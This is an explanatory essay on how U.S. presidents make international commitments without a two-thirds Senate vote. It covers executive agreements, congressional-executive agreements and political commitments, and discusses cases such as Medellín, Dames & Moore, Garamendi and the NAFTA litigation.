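# Executive agreements and nonbinding political commitments as routes around Senate treaty ratification

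## How can the United States make an international commitment without two-thirds of the Senate?

In American constitutional usage, a treaty is an international agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented to it. Article II of the Constitution describes no other way of making an international agreement, yet the United States makes most of its agreements in other ways. Presidents make binding agreements, which American lawyers call executive agreements, under an ordinary statute, an older treaty or their own constitutional powers. They also make promises to other governments that neither side intends to be legally binding, which American lawyers call political commitments or nonbinding instruments.

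International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding agreement between states, so the same document can be a treaty under international law and an executive agreement under U.S. law. Here the word has its American meaning, an agreement made with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

### From signature to ratification

The executive branch negotiates and signs treaties. George Washington tried consulting the Senate in person in August 1789, and observers reported that he was so frustrated that he vowed never to do it again, as Mulligan (2023) recounts in *International Law and Agreements*. He and other early presidents soon stopped asking for the Senate's views during negotiations, and senators now generally get involved after the text is finished.

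Signature alone does not usually make the United States a party to a treaty. The president first sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report it back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. It can also do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays before the Senate when a Congress ends, so inaction can last a very long time. The Senate received a treaty fixing the maritime boundary with Cuba in 1978, and in 2023 the executive branch was still applying its terms provisionally through successive two-year executive agreements.

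If a treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate gives its "advice and consent". Amendments and reservations need only a simple majority, but the resolution needs two-thirds.

The president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents to it, though news reports often say the Senate ratifies it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, such as a reservation limiting U.S. obligations, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. For most modern treaties, the final step is to exchange instruments of ratification with the other country or to deposit one with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

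### The alternatives

The other forms differ mainly in whose agreement the president needs at home.

| Form | Who must agree in the United States | Does it bind internationally? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia |
| Agreement under an existing treaty | The president, within the terms of a treaty that already has the Senate's consent | Yes | Criminal jurisdiction over US forces in Japan |
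| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress, by ordinary statute, before or after signature | Yes | The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | The 1973 agreement ending US participation in the Vietnam War |
| Political commitment | The president alone | No | The 1975 Helsinki Accords on security and human rights in Europe |

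Most executive agreements rest on a statute, as Bradley (2024) notes in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, so most do not bypass Congress. Congress authorised such agreements as early as 1792, when it allowed the postmaster general to arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed a selection of the State Department's published reports and found that the department still cites statutes more often than any other authority. However, some of those statutes contain no explicit power to conclude agreements, and the department generally does not explain how it reads them.

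The United States can make a political commitment without authorisation from Congress. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and so was the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026.

### Binding abroad, binding at home

The third column of the table shows whether the United States owes something to another state. People often confuse this with a separate question, which the column does not cover: whether the law that American officials, companies and courts must follow has changed.

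A treaty or one of its provisions is *self-executing* if it takes effect as federal law on ratification, without further action by Congress. A *non-self-executing* provision binds the United States equally toward other countries, but domestic courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes an implementing statute, which gives officials the domestic power to carry it out. Courts decide which kind a provision is from the treaty's wording and any condition the Senate attached. Lower courts have also held or suggested that some things always require an act of Congress, whatever the treaty says, and Mulligan lists spending money, creating crimes and raising revenue. If Congress never passes the necessary statute, domestic law stays the same and the United States may be in default on its commitment to other countries.

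The leading modern case arose from the murder conviction of José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican sentenced to death in Texas. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969 with the Senate's consent, requires the authorities to tell detained foreigners that they may ask for their consulate's help. Mexico complained to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, that American authorities had failed to do this. In 2004 the court ruled that 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed, even where state procedural rules would normally bar a late claim. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the ruling. Medellín returned to the Texas courts, relying on the ruling and the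 memorandum, but lost.

The Supreme Court upheld the Texas decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It accepted that the international ruling bound the United States under international law, but held that the treaties creating this obligation were not self-executing. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches. They also noted that the Charter's remedy is referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. They reasoned that a state that kept the option of vetoing enforcement had not meant to require its own courts to enforce the decisions automatically.

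The second half of the judgment, which matters more for presidents, held that Bush's memorandum could not turn a non-self-executing treaty obligation into domestic law, because only Congress can do that. The Supreme Court also held that when the Senate consents to a treaty on the understanding that it will have no domestic effect of its own, it implicitly forbids the president to create that effect alone. A president may still comply with the treaty by other lawful means, including powers that Congress has already granted, but not by making new law that binds the states.

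The Senate had approved every treaty in the case. Even a two-thirds vote, then, does not by itself guarantee that a treaty legally binds anyone inside the country. An AI inspection regime, under which states would declare large AI computing sites and let foreign or international inspectors check what is done there, would require access to private property on American soil. The form of the agreement determines how many legislators a president must win over at the start, and it affects whether officials would have any legal power to let the inspectors in.

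### Why presidents avoid the Senate

With all 100 senators present, 34 can defeat a treaty. A president's party rarely holds 67 seats, so a contested treaty nearly always needs votes from the opposition.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, by 48 votes to 51 on 13 October 1999. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) also lists Senator Robert Byrd as answering "present". The treaty fell 18 or 19 votes short of two-thirds, depending on whether he counts toward the total. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. The vote is weak evidence that the two-thirds rule is hard to meet, though people often cite it as proof, because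 the treaty did not win a simple majority either.

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is the better example. On 4 December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the 66 needed with 99 senators voting (Human Rights Watch, 2012). All 53 Democrats and independents who voted supported it, as did eight Republicans, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219*. The same tally would have been enough to pass an ordinary statute, but the treaty failed because it needed two-thirds.

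The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Three senators did not vote, which lowered the two-thirds threshold to 65. Going by the party figures in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*, Democrats and independents supplied 58 votes, so the treaty needed at least seven Republicans, and it got 13. The administration had to bargain for them. In November, Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had led the campaign against the test ban treaty, said he did not think the Senate could finish New START that year, citing unresolved issues over the treaty and nuclear modernisation. Republicans had just gained six Senate seats, and Arms Control Today reported one Senate staffer's view that the administration would now have to offer more to get the treaty approved. The Washington Times (2010) reported that no ratified arms-control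 pact of its kind had received fewer votes in favour.

Even when presidents win ratification, the two-thirds rule forces them to spend time bargaining with senators who have no particular reason to help them. Delay can block a treaty as effectively as a "no" vote. The United States did not ratify the 1948 Genocide Convention until 1988.

### How many agreements are still treaties

Until the late nineteenth century, most American international agreements went through the Senate. The best long count for the period after that comes from the State Department, which found 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989 (cited in Bradley). Treaties made up a little under 6 per cent of the total.

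The treaty share has probably fallen since. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) describes fewer treaties with each administration, while the government continued to make hundreds of binding agreements. At one point in his first term, Donald Trump had sent the Senate only one treaty, which Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* called a historic low.

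An exact figure for the last few years would be hard to trust. The Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to report its executive agreements to Congress since 1972. Lawfare reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the State Department failed to meet its duties under the act from 2023 to 2025. If agreements go unreported, any count based on the reports overstates the share of commitments made by treaty. Older counts also omit nonbinding instruments altogether.

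The count also distorts in the other direction, because it gives a postal arrangement the same weight as a nuclear arms treaty. Mulligan lists the subjects that presidents have traditionally handled by treaty in all or many cases: mutual defence, extradition, human rights, arms control, taxation and the final settlement of boundaries. The 6 per cent is a fair measure of how often presidents use the Senate route, but a much weaker measure of how many important commitments still go through it.

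### How the State Department picks a form

The executive branch chooses the form of an international agreement through the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, named after a departmental circular of December 1955. The current rules are in *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the department's Foreign Affairs Manual. Before officials open talks on a treaty or any other significant agreement, they need written authorisation from the secretary of state or a delegate. Permission to negotiate does not include permission to sign. Each request comes with a memorandum of law from the department's legal office that sets out the legal authority for the recommended type of agreement.

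When the form is in doubt, the department's treaty lawyers look at the question first. If they think it serious and cannot resolve it with the other bureaus, it goes to the secretary. The manual directs officials to weigh eight factors:

1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole
2. whether it is meant to affect state laws
3. whether it can take effect without new legislation from Congress
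4. what the United States has done with similar agreements before
5. which form Congress prefers
6. how formal the agreement ought to be
7. how long it will last, how quickly it is needed, and whether it is routine or short-term
8. what other countries generally do with similar agreements

The manual does not weight or rank the factors, and they can easily conflict. A major arms agreement that both governments want in force within weeks looks like a treaty under the first factor and an executive agreement under the seventh. The preference of Congress is one of the eight factors. Under the manual, officials should also consult congressional leaders and committees on doubtful cases, but only "as may be appropriate".

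No court has set out which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have, a federal appeals court held that the question was a political one that judges could not decide. The Senate has had to protect its role itself. When it consented to several arms control treaties in the 1990s, it declared that it would consider any agreement limiting American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as a treaty.

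The eight factors help officials choose among binding forms, so they do not apply when a president makes a nonbinding political commitment. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cited only the president's Article II powers for every such commitment in the reports it published through July 2026. In the department's standard wording, those powers include deciding "the form and manner in which the Executive engages in diplomacy".

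## What can a president promise alone?

A sole executive agreement needs no vote in either house of Congress. Presidents and their lawyers infer the power to make one from other powers in Article II of the Constitution. The courts read the president's power to receive foreign ambassadors as a power to decide which governments the United States recognises. Command of the armed forces is the usual basis for armistices and for arrangements about troops abroad. The president's role in conducting diplomacy also led to a long practice of settling Americans' claims against foreign governments over debts, broken contracts and seized property.

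Almost all of the Supreme Court's decisions about this power come from disputes over money, so they are a poor guide to what a president could promise on other subjects.

### A bank deposit and an insurance fund

On 16 November 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government and exchanged letters with Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs. The exchange included the Litvinov Assignment, in which the Soviet Union handed the United States its claims against Americans, in preparation for a final settlement of debts on both sides. Roosevelt promised to tell Moscow how much the United States collected. He did not send the arrangement to the Senate.

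One of the claims was for money that a Russian company, Petrograd Metal Works, had deposited with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. In 1918 the Soviet government dissolved the company and nationalised its property, wherever it was. The United States sued Belmont's executors for the deposit. The lower courts ruled against it, reasoning that the money was in New York and that handing it over would give effect to a confiscation, against the state's public policy.

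The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). Justice George Sutherland treated the recognition, the exchange of ambassadors and the assignment as parts of one transaction, which the president could complete without the Senate and which overrode any conflicting state policy. For the purposes of foreign relations, he wrote, "the State of New York does not exist". The executors could not rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, because the Soviet government had taken the property from a Russian company and the executors were only holding the money.

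Sutherland's language is much broader than what the Court decided. The justices held only that the government's complaint could proceed, and they left open any rival claims to the fund. Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought New York was free to refuse to honour the transfer, but saw no sign that it had a policy of doing so.

Five years later, the federal government faced rival claimants to assets of the First Russian Insurance Company. The company had opened a New York branch in 1907 and deposited assets with the state's superintendent of insurance to secure its policies. After the state wound up the branch and paid everyone who had dealt with it, more than $1 million remained. New York's highest court ordered the superintendent to pay the company's foreign creditors and then its directors, but the federal government claimed the whole surplus under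 the Litvinov Assignment.

The federal government won *United States v. Pink* (1942). The Supreme Court held that the power to recognise a government includes the power to remove obstacles to recognition, and it called the settlement of Americans' claims "a modest implied power of the President". It gave executive agreements made under this power a "similar dignity" to treaties, so state law had to yield. The foreign creditors lost money that a state court had already awarded them. However, the justices pointed out that the New York branch's creditors had all been paid, and declined to say whether an executive agreement could have overridden New York's protection of them. They also noted that Congress had tacitly accepted the policy in 1939 by authorising the appointment of a commissioner to sort out American claims against the Soviet Union.

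### Jackson's three categories

Both Soviet cases involved a conflict between a president and a state, so they offer little guidance on a president who acts without Congress or against it. For that, American lawyers turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. No statute gave him that power, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

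Justice Robert Jackson, in his *Youngstown* concurrence, wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" with what Congress has done. He sorted the possibilities into three:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its maximum, because it combines his own with whatever Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where Congress's silence may in practice invite him to act.
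3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson himself called the grouping over-simplified, but it is still the best tool for judging a sole executive agreement, as long as it is applied to each promise separately. The same agreement can contain one promise that a statute fully supports and another that depends on Congress saying nothing.

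### The Algiers Accords

The agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis was mixed in this way. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later, Jimmy Carter declared an emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president block foreign property.

American banks and contractors wanted that money. On 23 November the Treasury gave them a general licence to sue Iran and obtain attachments, which are court orders that hold a defendant's property so that it is available if the plaintiff wins. The licence did not let them collect on a judgment, and under the Treasury's rules the president could revoke it at any time. Creditors eventually filed about 400 suits under it, according to a history that the Justice Department published with its legal opinions from the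 crisis.

Algerian officials carried proposals between the American and Iranian negotiators, who never met during the final talks. American law affected the amount they settled on. Iran was willing to accept $9.5 billion if the United States paid immediately. American negotiators replied that commercial banks in the United States held part of the money under attachment and would go to court before releasing it. But government lawyers had concluded in October that the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, could obey a presidential order without first asking a judge to lift the attachments. The two sides agreed on $7.955 billion up front. Of that, $3.667 billion was to pay off Iran's loans from banking syndicates and $1.418 billion was to stay in escrow for disputed debts, which left about $2.9 billion for Iran.

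Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher initialled the Algiers Accords on 19 January 1981, Carter's last full day in office. Iran refused to sign anything jointly with the United States, so Algeria issued the main terms as declarations to which both governments adhered. Iran would free the 52 remaining hostages. The United States would return the frozen assets, lift its sanctions and end American companies' lawsuits against Iran. A new nine-member tribunal in The Hague would hear those claims instead. Iran would back the tribunal's awards with a $1 billion security account and top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The United States also promised to bar the hostages from suing Iran and to help Iran pursue the fortune of its deposed Shah.

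Carter issued ten executive orders that day to carry this out. The attorney general approved them in a formal opinion, and the Justice Department's *Legality of the International Agreement with Iran and Its Implementing Executive Orders* cites IEEPA as the authority for the money transfers. The aircraft carrying the hostages left about half an hour after Ronald Reagan became president.

### Reagan's lawyers look for a way out

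The Reagan administration inherited the agreement and already had what it wanted from Iran. Some commentators argued that a bargain struck over hostages could not bind anyone. The attorney general asked for advice from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch.

The Office of Legal Counsel replied on 29 January with *Review of Domestic and International Legal Implications of Implementing the Agreement* (1981). Its lawyers found each of Carter's orders within his powers, then turned to international law. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Neither country was a party to the convention, but the International Court of Justice had accepted the rule as general law.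 The Accords counted as a treaty for this purpose, regardless of what American lawyers called them. The court had found in 1980 that Iran was holding the hostages to put pressure on the United States. Washington had also given up compensation claims it had already won in that court, and the lawyers could see no reason for this except the threat to the hostages.

They found a persuasive case that the agreement had never existed in law, so Reagan could repudiate it without breaking a promise or adopt it with a simple statement. They expected American courts to treat the choice as his alone. They cited *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), in which the justices had refused to block Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan. They thought the choice was even more clearly the president's here, because an executive agreement is "the Executive's to make and to terminate".

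A second opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Agreement with Iran Can Be Treated as Void in Part* (1981), advised on 5 February that the United States had to honour all of the agreement or none of it. If Reagan kept the tribunal but dropped, say, the promises about the Shah's property, Iran could take the dispute to the tribunal, terminate the agreement or retaliate proportionately without using force.

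Reagan could keep the agreement with Iran by executive order, but he would have needed Congress to gain much from repudiating it. About $3.2 billion of Iranian assets was still in the United States, and the Office of Legal Counsel thought that paying American claimants out of it would take new legislation, first to give the government title to the assets and then to set up a body to decide the claims.

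On 24 February he announced that he would "ratify" the Accords, using the word loosely, since the Senate had no part in it. His order suspended the companies' lawsuits instead of dismissing them. If the tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction over a claim, the company could resume its American suit.

The episode shows that a sole executive agreement can survive a change of president and party within hours of signature, even when the new president has a good legal argument for dropping it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agreements, because few of them involve a plausible claim of duress or a billion-dollar fund for American creditors.

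### Dames & Moore

The United States had promised to release the rest of Iran's money by 19 July 1981. Two federal appeals courts upheld the president's orders that spring, but a trial judge in New York ruled against them, and only the Supreme Court could settle the matter in time. The Court took a case brought by Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it $3,436,694.30 for site studies for a nuclear power plant. The company had attached Iranian bank assets and won a judgment before the president voided the attachment and suspended the lawsuit. The justices heard argument less than two weeks after accepting the case and ruled on 2 July.

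In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court considered the president's actions in two parts. It readily upheld his orders cancelling the attachments and transferring the money, because IEEPA lets a president "nullify" interests in foreign property and "compel" its transfer. Congress had therefore authorized the orders, which placed them in Jackson's first category.

Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify. Justice William Rehnquist found no authority for it in IEEPA or in the Hostage Act of 1868, which tells presidents to use means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. On a strict reading, that left the president in the twilight zone. But Rehnquist said that real cases fall along a spectrum, and he found enough in Congress's past behaviour to place this one closer to congressional approval. Presidents had settled claims by executive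 agreement for generations, with at least ten binding settlements since 1952. Congress had passed a statute in 1949 to distribute the proceeds of such settlements and had repeatedly amended it to cover new ones. It had also held hearings on the Accords without objecting.

| Promise in the Accords | Authority | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return frozen assets and cancel attachments | IEEPA | The Supreme Court upheld it under the statute |
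| Send companies' claims to a tribunal | The president's claims power, plus Congress's acquiescence | The Supreme Court upheld it on narrow grounds |
| Bar the hostages' suits | The Justice Department cited the claims power, IEEPA and the Hostage Act | Appeals courts dismissed the suits because Iran had sovereign immunity |
| Help Iran recover the Shah's fortune | IEEPA for the freeze; government filings for the lawsuits | New York courts dismissed Iran's suits anyway |

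A president can promise that the government will make an argument in court, but has much less power to promise the result. The US government told the New York courts that sovereign immunity did not bar Iran's case, as it had promised to do in the Algiers Accords. The state's highest court still dismissed the case because the dispute had too little connection with New York, and held that the Accords did not guarantee Iran a hearing on the merits.

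Rehnquist ended by stressing that the decision was narrow. The justices held that a president may settle claims where the settlement is necessary to resolve a major foreign policy dispute and Congress has acquiesced, but they did not recognise a general power to do so. They also left the company free to seek compensation from the government later.

### Garamendi

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) took the power further than any other decision. In July 2000 Bill Clinton agreed with the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, that Germany would set up a 10 billion Deutschmark fund for victims of the Nazis. In return, the United States would tell American courts that its foreign policy favoured resolving such claims only through the fund, and would use its best efforts to persuade state governments to respect it.

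California had meanwhile passed a law requiring insurers that did business there to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. An insurer that refused could lose its licence. The agreement with Germany did not mention disclosure laws, and Clinton had not promised to override state laws. The Supreme Court still struck the California law down, five to four, because it interfered with the president's policy of settling such claims through negotiation and voluntary cooperation.

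In *Belmont* and *Pink*, the United States was enforcing rights it had gained from an agreement. In *Garamendi*, the Supreme Court set aside a state law because it interfered with the policy behind an agreement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that judges should not displace a state law on that basis when the agreement itself did not address it. Her objection is strong because the majority's approach would let a president displace state law without ever saying he meant to.

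The Court limited these decisions five years later in *Medellín*, the Texas death-penalty case. The Bush administration had relied on them to defend the president's memorandum to state courts. The majority replied that the earlier cases involved a narrow set of agreements, those settling civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals, and that those agreements rested on a long practice that Congress had accepted. Nobody could point to a similar practice of presidents giving orders to state criminal courts.

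### What the president cannot promise alone

The clearest limit on what a president can promise alone is money, because Article I bars spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by law. The Algiers Accords were possible partly because the money involved belonged to Iran. When a presidential commission proposed paying the former government hostages $12.50 for each day of captivity, it had to address the recommendation to Congress.

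A president cannot create a federal crime by agreement. He can use penalties that Congress has already enacted, such as those for violating an order under IEEPA, but only for conduct the statute covers. The Justice Department history records other limits on presidential power that government lawyers identified during the Iran hostage crisis. They advised that Carter could freeze Iran's property but could not take ownership of it without a declared war or new legislation, and that he could not extradite the Shah to Iran because no treaty or statute authorised it.

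Under the prevailing view, a sole executive agreement cannot override a federal statute. In the leading case, *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement with Canada restricting potato exports because the president had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court affirmed on other grounds and has never directly endorsed the rule. A few lawyers have read the "similar dignity" phrase in *Pink* to mean that an executive agreement, like a self-executing treaty, could displace an earlier statute, but the phrase is weak support because *Pink* was about state law. Carter's lawyers advised in November 1980 that Congress could pass a statute overriding a claims settlement for domestic purposes.

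The main exception is recognition. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, on the ground that Congress has no say in whose territory the United States recognises. Most foreign policy promises lack this protection. The June 2026 memorandum with Iran includes a pledge to waive sanctions on Iranian oil, but Jack Goldsmith argued in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that the 2015 review statute forbids the waivers.

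Executive agreements must also comply with the Bill of Rights, including its protection against unreasonable searches. A plurality of the justices stated the general rule in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned agreements that let American military courts try soldiers' wives overseas.

### How far the power extends

Scholars disagree about what these cases establish. Phillip Trimble (1986), in the encyclopedia entry *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, read the 1981 decision as support for very broad presidential power. The argument for that reading is mainly historical. Presidents have made such agreements since the early republic, Congress has seldom resisted, and the Supreme Court accepts that long practice known to Congress can inform what "executive power" means. Other governments also need to know that the person they are negotiating with can conclude an agreement.

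Michael Ramsey took a much narrower view of the president's power in a 1998 article on executive agreements and the treaty power. He argued that presidents may make minor agreements alone, but that these do not become domestic law, since the Constitution gives that status only to itself, federal statutes and treaties. In 2007, Bradford Clark argued that the agreements in the leading cases overrode other law only where the president had some independent power to do so, and that an agreement adds nothing to that power.

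The case law better supports the narrower view of what a president can promise alone. The Supreme Court has used expansive language, especially in *Belmont*, but the agreements it has enforced all concerned claims, and *Medellín* confines those rulings to that subject. Past practice is also weaker evidence of presidential power than it looks. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*, the Court rejected the argument that earlier presidents' seizures of private businesses had deprived Congress of its exclusive power to make the laws. No settled test exists for agreements outside claims, recognition and the command of troops. Louis Henkin, whose treatise the justices cited in *Dames & Moore*, conceded that nobody had said which agreements a president can make alone and which need the Senate.

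None of the agreements in these claims cases required an American company to let anyone onto its premises. The steel seizure case was the one in this group that involved physical control of private property, and the president lost it.

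## When can a vote of both houses replace two-thirds of the Senate?

Congress can pass a statute authorizing the president in advance to conclude agreements within its terms, or it can approve a finished agreement by statute, as it did with NAFTA. Both methods produce a congressional-executive agreement, which puts the president in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

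Members of Congress know what they are approving when they vote on a finished agreement, but when they delegate in advance they give future presidents power to make agreements that nobody may have thought of yet. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) makes the fullest case for replacing treaties with statutes, but accepts only approval afterwards as an adequate substitute for the Senate's consent. Hathaway's *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009) says that presidents make the vast majority of American agreements alone. Since most of those agreements cite a statute, this description is accurate only if an old, broad delegation does not really constrain the president, which seems fair where the statute does not mention agreements at all.

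### Counting the votes

A statute needs a simple majority in each house, but a minority in the Senate can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster), and ending the debate takes 60 votes. In practice, a president needs 67 senators for a treaty and 60 for a statute, unless an earlier law limits the time for debate on the statute.

| Route | House of Representatives | Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | No vote | 67 |
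| Statute approving a finished agreement | 218 | 60 to end debate, then 51 to pass |
| The same, where a law limits debate | 218 | 51 |
| Agreement under authority that Congress delegated earlier | No new vote | No new vote |
| Blocking an agreement that takes effect unless Congress objects, over the president's veto | 290 | 67 |

These figures assume that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote. The vice president can break a tie in the Senate, so 50 senators are sometimes enough to pass a bill.

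Trade agreements have been the easiest to approve by a vote of both houses. Under trade promotion authority, usually called fast track, Congress sets the negotiating objectives beforehand and promises a yes-or-no vote on the result, with no amendments and limited debate. Appleton's *Reciprocal in Name Only* notes that Congress used it for NAFTA, the World Trade Organization agreements and NAFTA's successor. The authority expired on 1 July 2021, and Congress has not renewed it.

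NAFTA passed the House by 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38 in November 1993. The disability rights convention failed in 2012 with the same Senate vote.

Some agreements that the Senate rejects as treaties would also fail as statutes. Yoo noted in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001) that most international lawyers think Clinton could have submitted the nuclear test ban as a statute. But the ban lacked even a simple majority in the Senate, so it would have failed as a statute too. Choosing a statute also gives the House a veto that it does not have over treaties, which could hurt a president whose opponents control that chamber.

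The House often has a role even when an agreement is submitted as a treaty. In 1796, during a dispute over the Jay Treaty with Britain, it resolved that a treaty regulating matters within Congress's powers depends on a law to carry it out. A treaty that needs an implementing statute therefore requires the votes of 67 senators and then a bill passed by both houses. A single statute can instead approve an agreement and change domestic law to match, as the NAFTA Implementation Act did.

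### Are treaties and statutes interchangeable?

Article II does not say that a treaty is the only way to make an international agreement. Elsewhere, the Constitution forbids the states to make treaties but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The drafters evidently knew of international agreements that were not treaties. Nobody is sure how they distinguished the two, and the Supreme Court wrote in 1978 that whatever distinct meanings they had in mind "were soon lost".

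Bruce Ackerman and David Golove published the best-known defence of the statute route, *Is NAFTA Constitutional?*, in 1995. They accepted that the country's practice had been different for its first 150 years. In *Against Free-Form Formalism*, Golove (1998) summarised their argument that the decisive turn from isolationism at the end of the Second World War was a "constitutional moment" that changed the meaning of the Treaty Clause. In 1945 the House debated a constitutional amendment to replace the two-thirds rule with a majority of both chambers. The amendment failed, partly because many members thought they could get the same result without it. That year both houses used an ordinary statute to approve the Bretton Woods agreements, which set up the postwar economic order. Ackerman and Golove also made a narrower argument, which does not depend on constitutional moments, that the text is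 ambiguous and can reasonably be read to allow approval by statute.

Laurence Tribe rejected both the method and the conclusion in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995). He argued that the absence of the word "only" from the Treaty Clause does not create a second way to make the same agreements. He thought such a loose reading of the Constitution would even let Congress make international agreements without the president, although Article II puts the president in charge of negotiating them. In his view, the Senate should have voted on NAFTA, the World Trade Organization and Bretton Woods as treaties.

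The two sides agree on much of the history. *The Fate of the Exclusive Treaty Power* (Williams, 2022) cites a passage in which Tribe himself described the rise of the congressional-executive agreement in 1945. They disagree about whether a change in practice can alter what the Constitution requires. The failed amendment can support either answer. It suggests that Congress thought approval by statute was already lawful, but also that some members thought the two-thirds rule would stay in force until the Constitution was amended.

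Golove replied in 1998 that for each of Tribe's textual arguments he could build an equally strong one for the other side. That leaves the text inconclusive on whether statutes are a lawful substitute, so decades of accepted practice are a good reason to prefer the reading that permits them.

John Yoo argued instead that the choice depends on an agreement's subject. Agreements on matters within Congress's legislative powers, such as trade, must go through both houses, so that the same process makes the law whether or not a foreign government is involved. He reserved treaties for subjects beyond Congress's powers and for areas where the powers of Congress and the president overlap and compete. Arms control would seem to require a treaty under this view, since Congress raises the armed forces and the president commands them. Peter Spiro also defended separate domains for treaties and agreements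 approved by both houses, but based them more on long-accepted practice than on the Constitution's text.

Both theories depend partly on practice being orderly, and Hathaway found that it was not when she examined US agreements from the 1980s and 1990s. Presidents sent most free trade agreements to both houses, but sent some investment agreements to both houses and others to the Senate alone. They submitted the Law of the Sea Convention as a treaty, but most other fisheries and maritime agreements as congressional-executive agreements. They handled human rights agreements as treaties, a habit she traced to the 1950s, when opponents feared that such agreements would help people challenge racial segregation. She concluded that history explains the pattern better than any principle does.

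Hathaway wants both houses to approve nearly every agreement that now goes only to the Senate. She argues that this would give the people's representatives in the House a say, stop a small minority of senators from blocking agreements, and usually remove the need for separate implementing legislation. Congress could also write limits on withdrawal into the statute. These are good reasons for a president to seek a statute where that is lawful, but they do not answer Tribe's objection that convenience cannot change the Constitution.

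*Reflections on Treaties' End* (Opinio Juris, 2008) notes that even Hathaway would keep treaties for subjects on which Congress has no power to legislate. The Supreme Court recognised this gap in Congress's power in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), when it upheld a law protecting migratory birds because the law carried out a treaty. It did not ask whether Congress could have passed the law without one. The gap has since narrowed because the Court now reads Congress's power over commerce more broadly.

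A clear majority of scholars think a congressional-executive agreement is a complete alternative to a treaty. Louis Henkin agreed, but warned that doubts might arise if a president used one for a major alliance or a disarmament arrangement.

### The NAFTA case

In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States*, labour unions and a group promoting American-made products asked the courts to declare NAFTA void because two-thirds of the Senate had not approved it. A federal trial judge in Alabama ruled against them on the merits. He held that Congress's power over foreign commerce and the president's authority in foreign affairs were enough to support the agreement, even if NAFTA counted as a treaty.

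In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit held that the plaintiffs had standing to sue, because NAFTA had plausibly cost jobs, but that the choice of procedure for approving it was a political question. The court ordered the trial court to vacate its decision and dismiss the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. NAFTA therefore stayed in force without an appellate ruling on whether its approval was constitutional.

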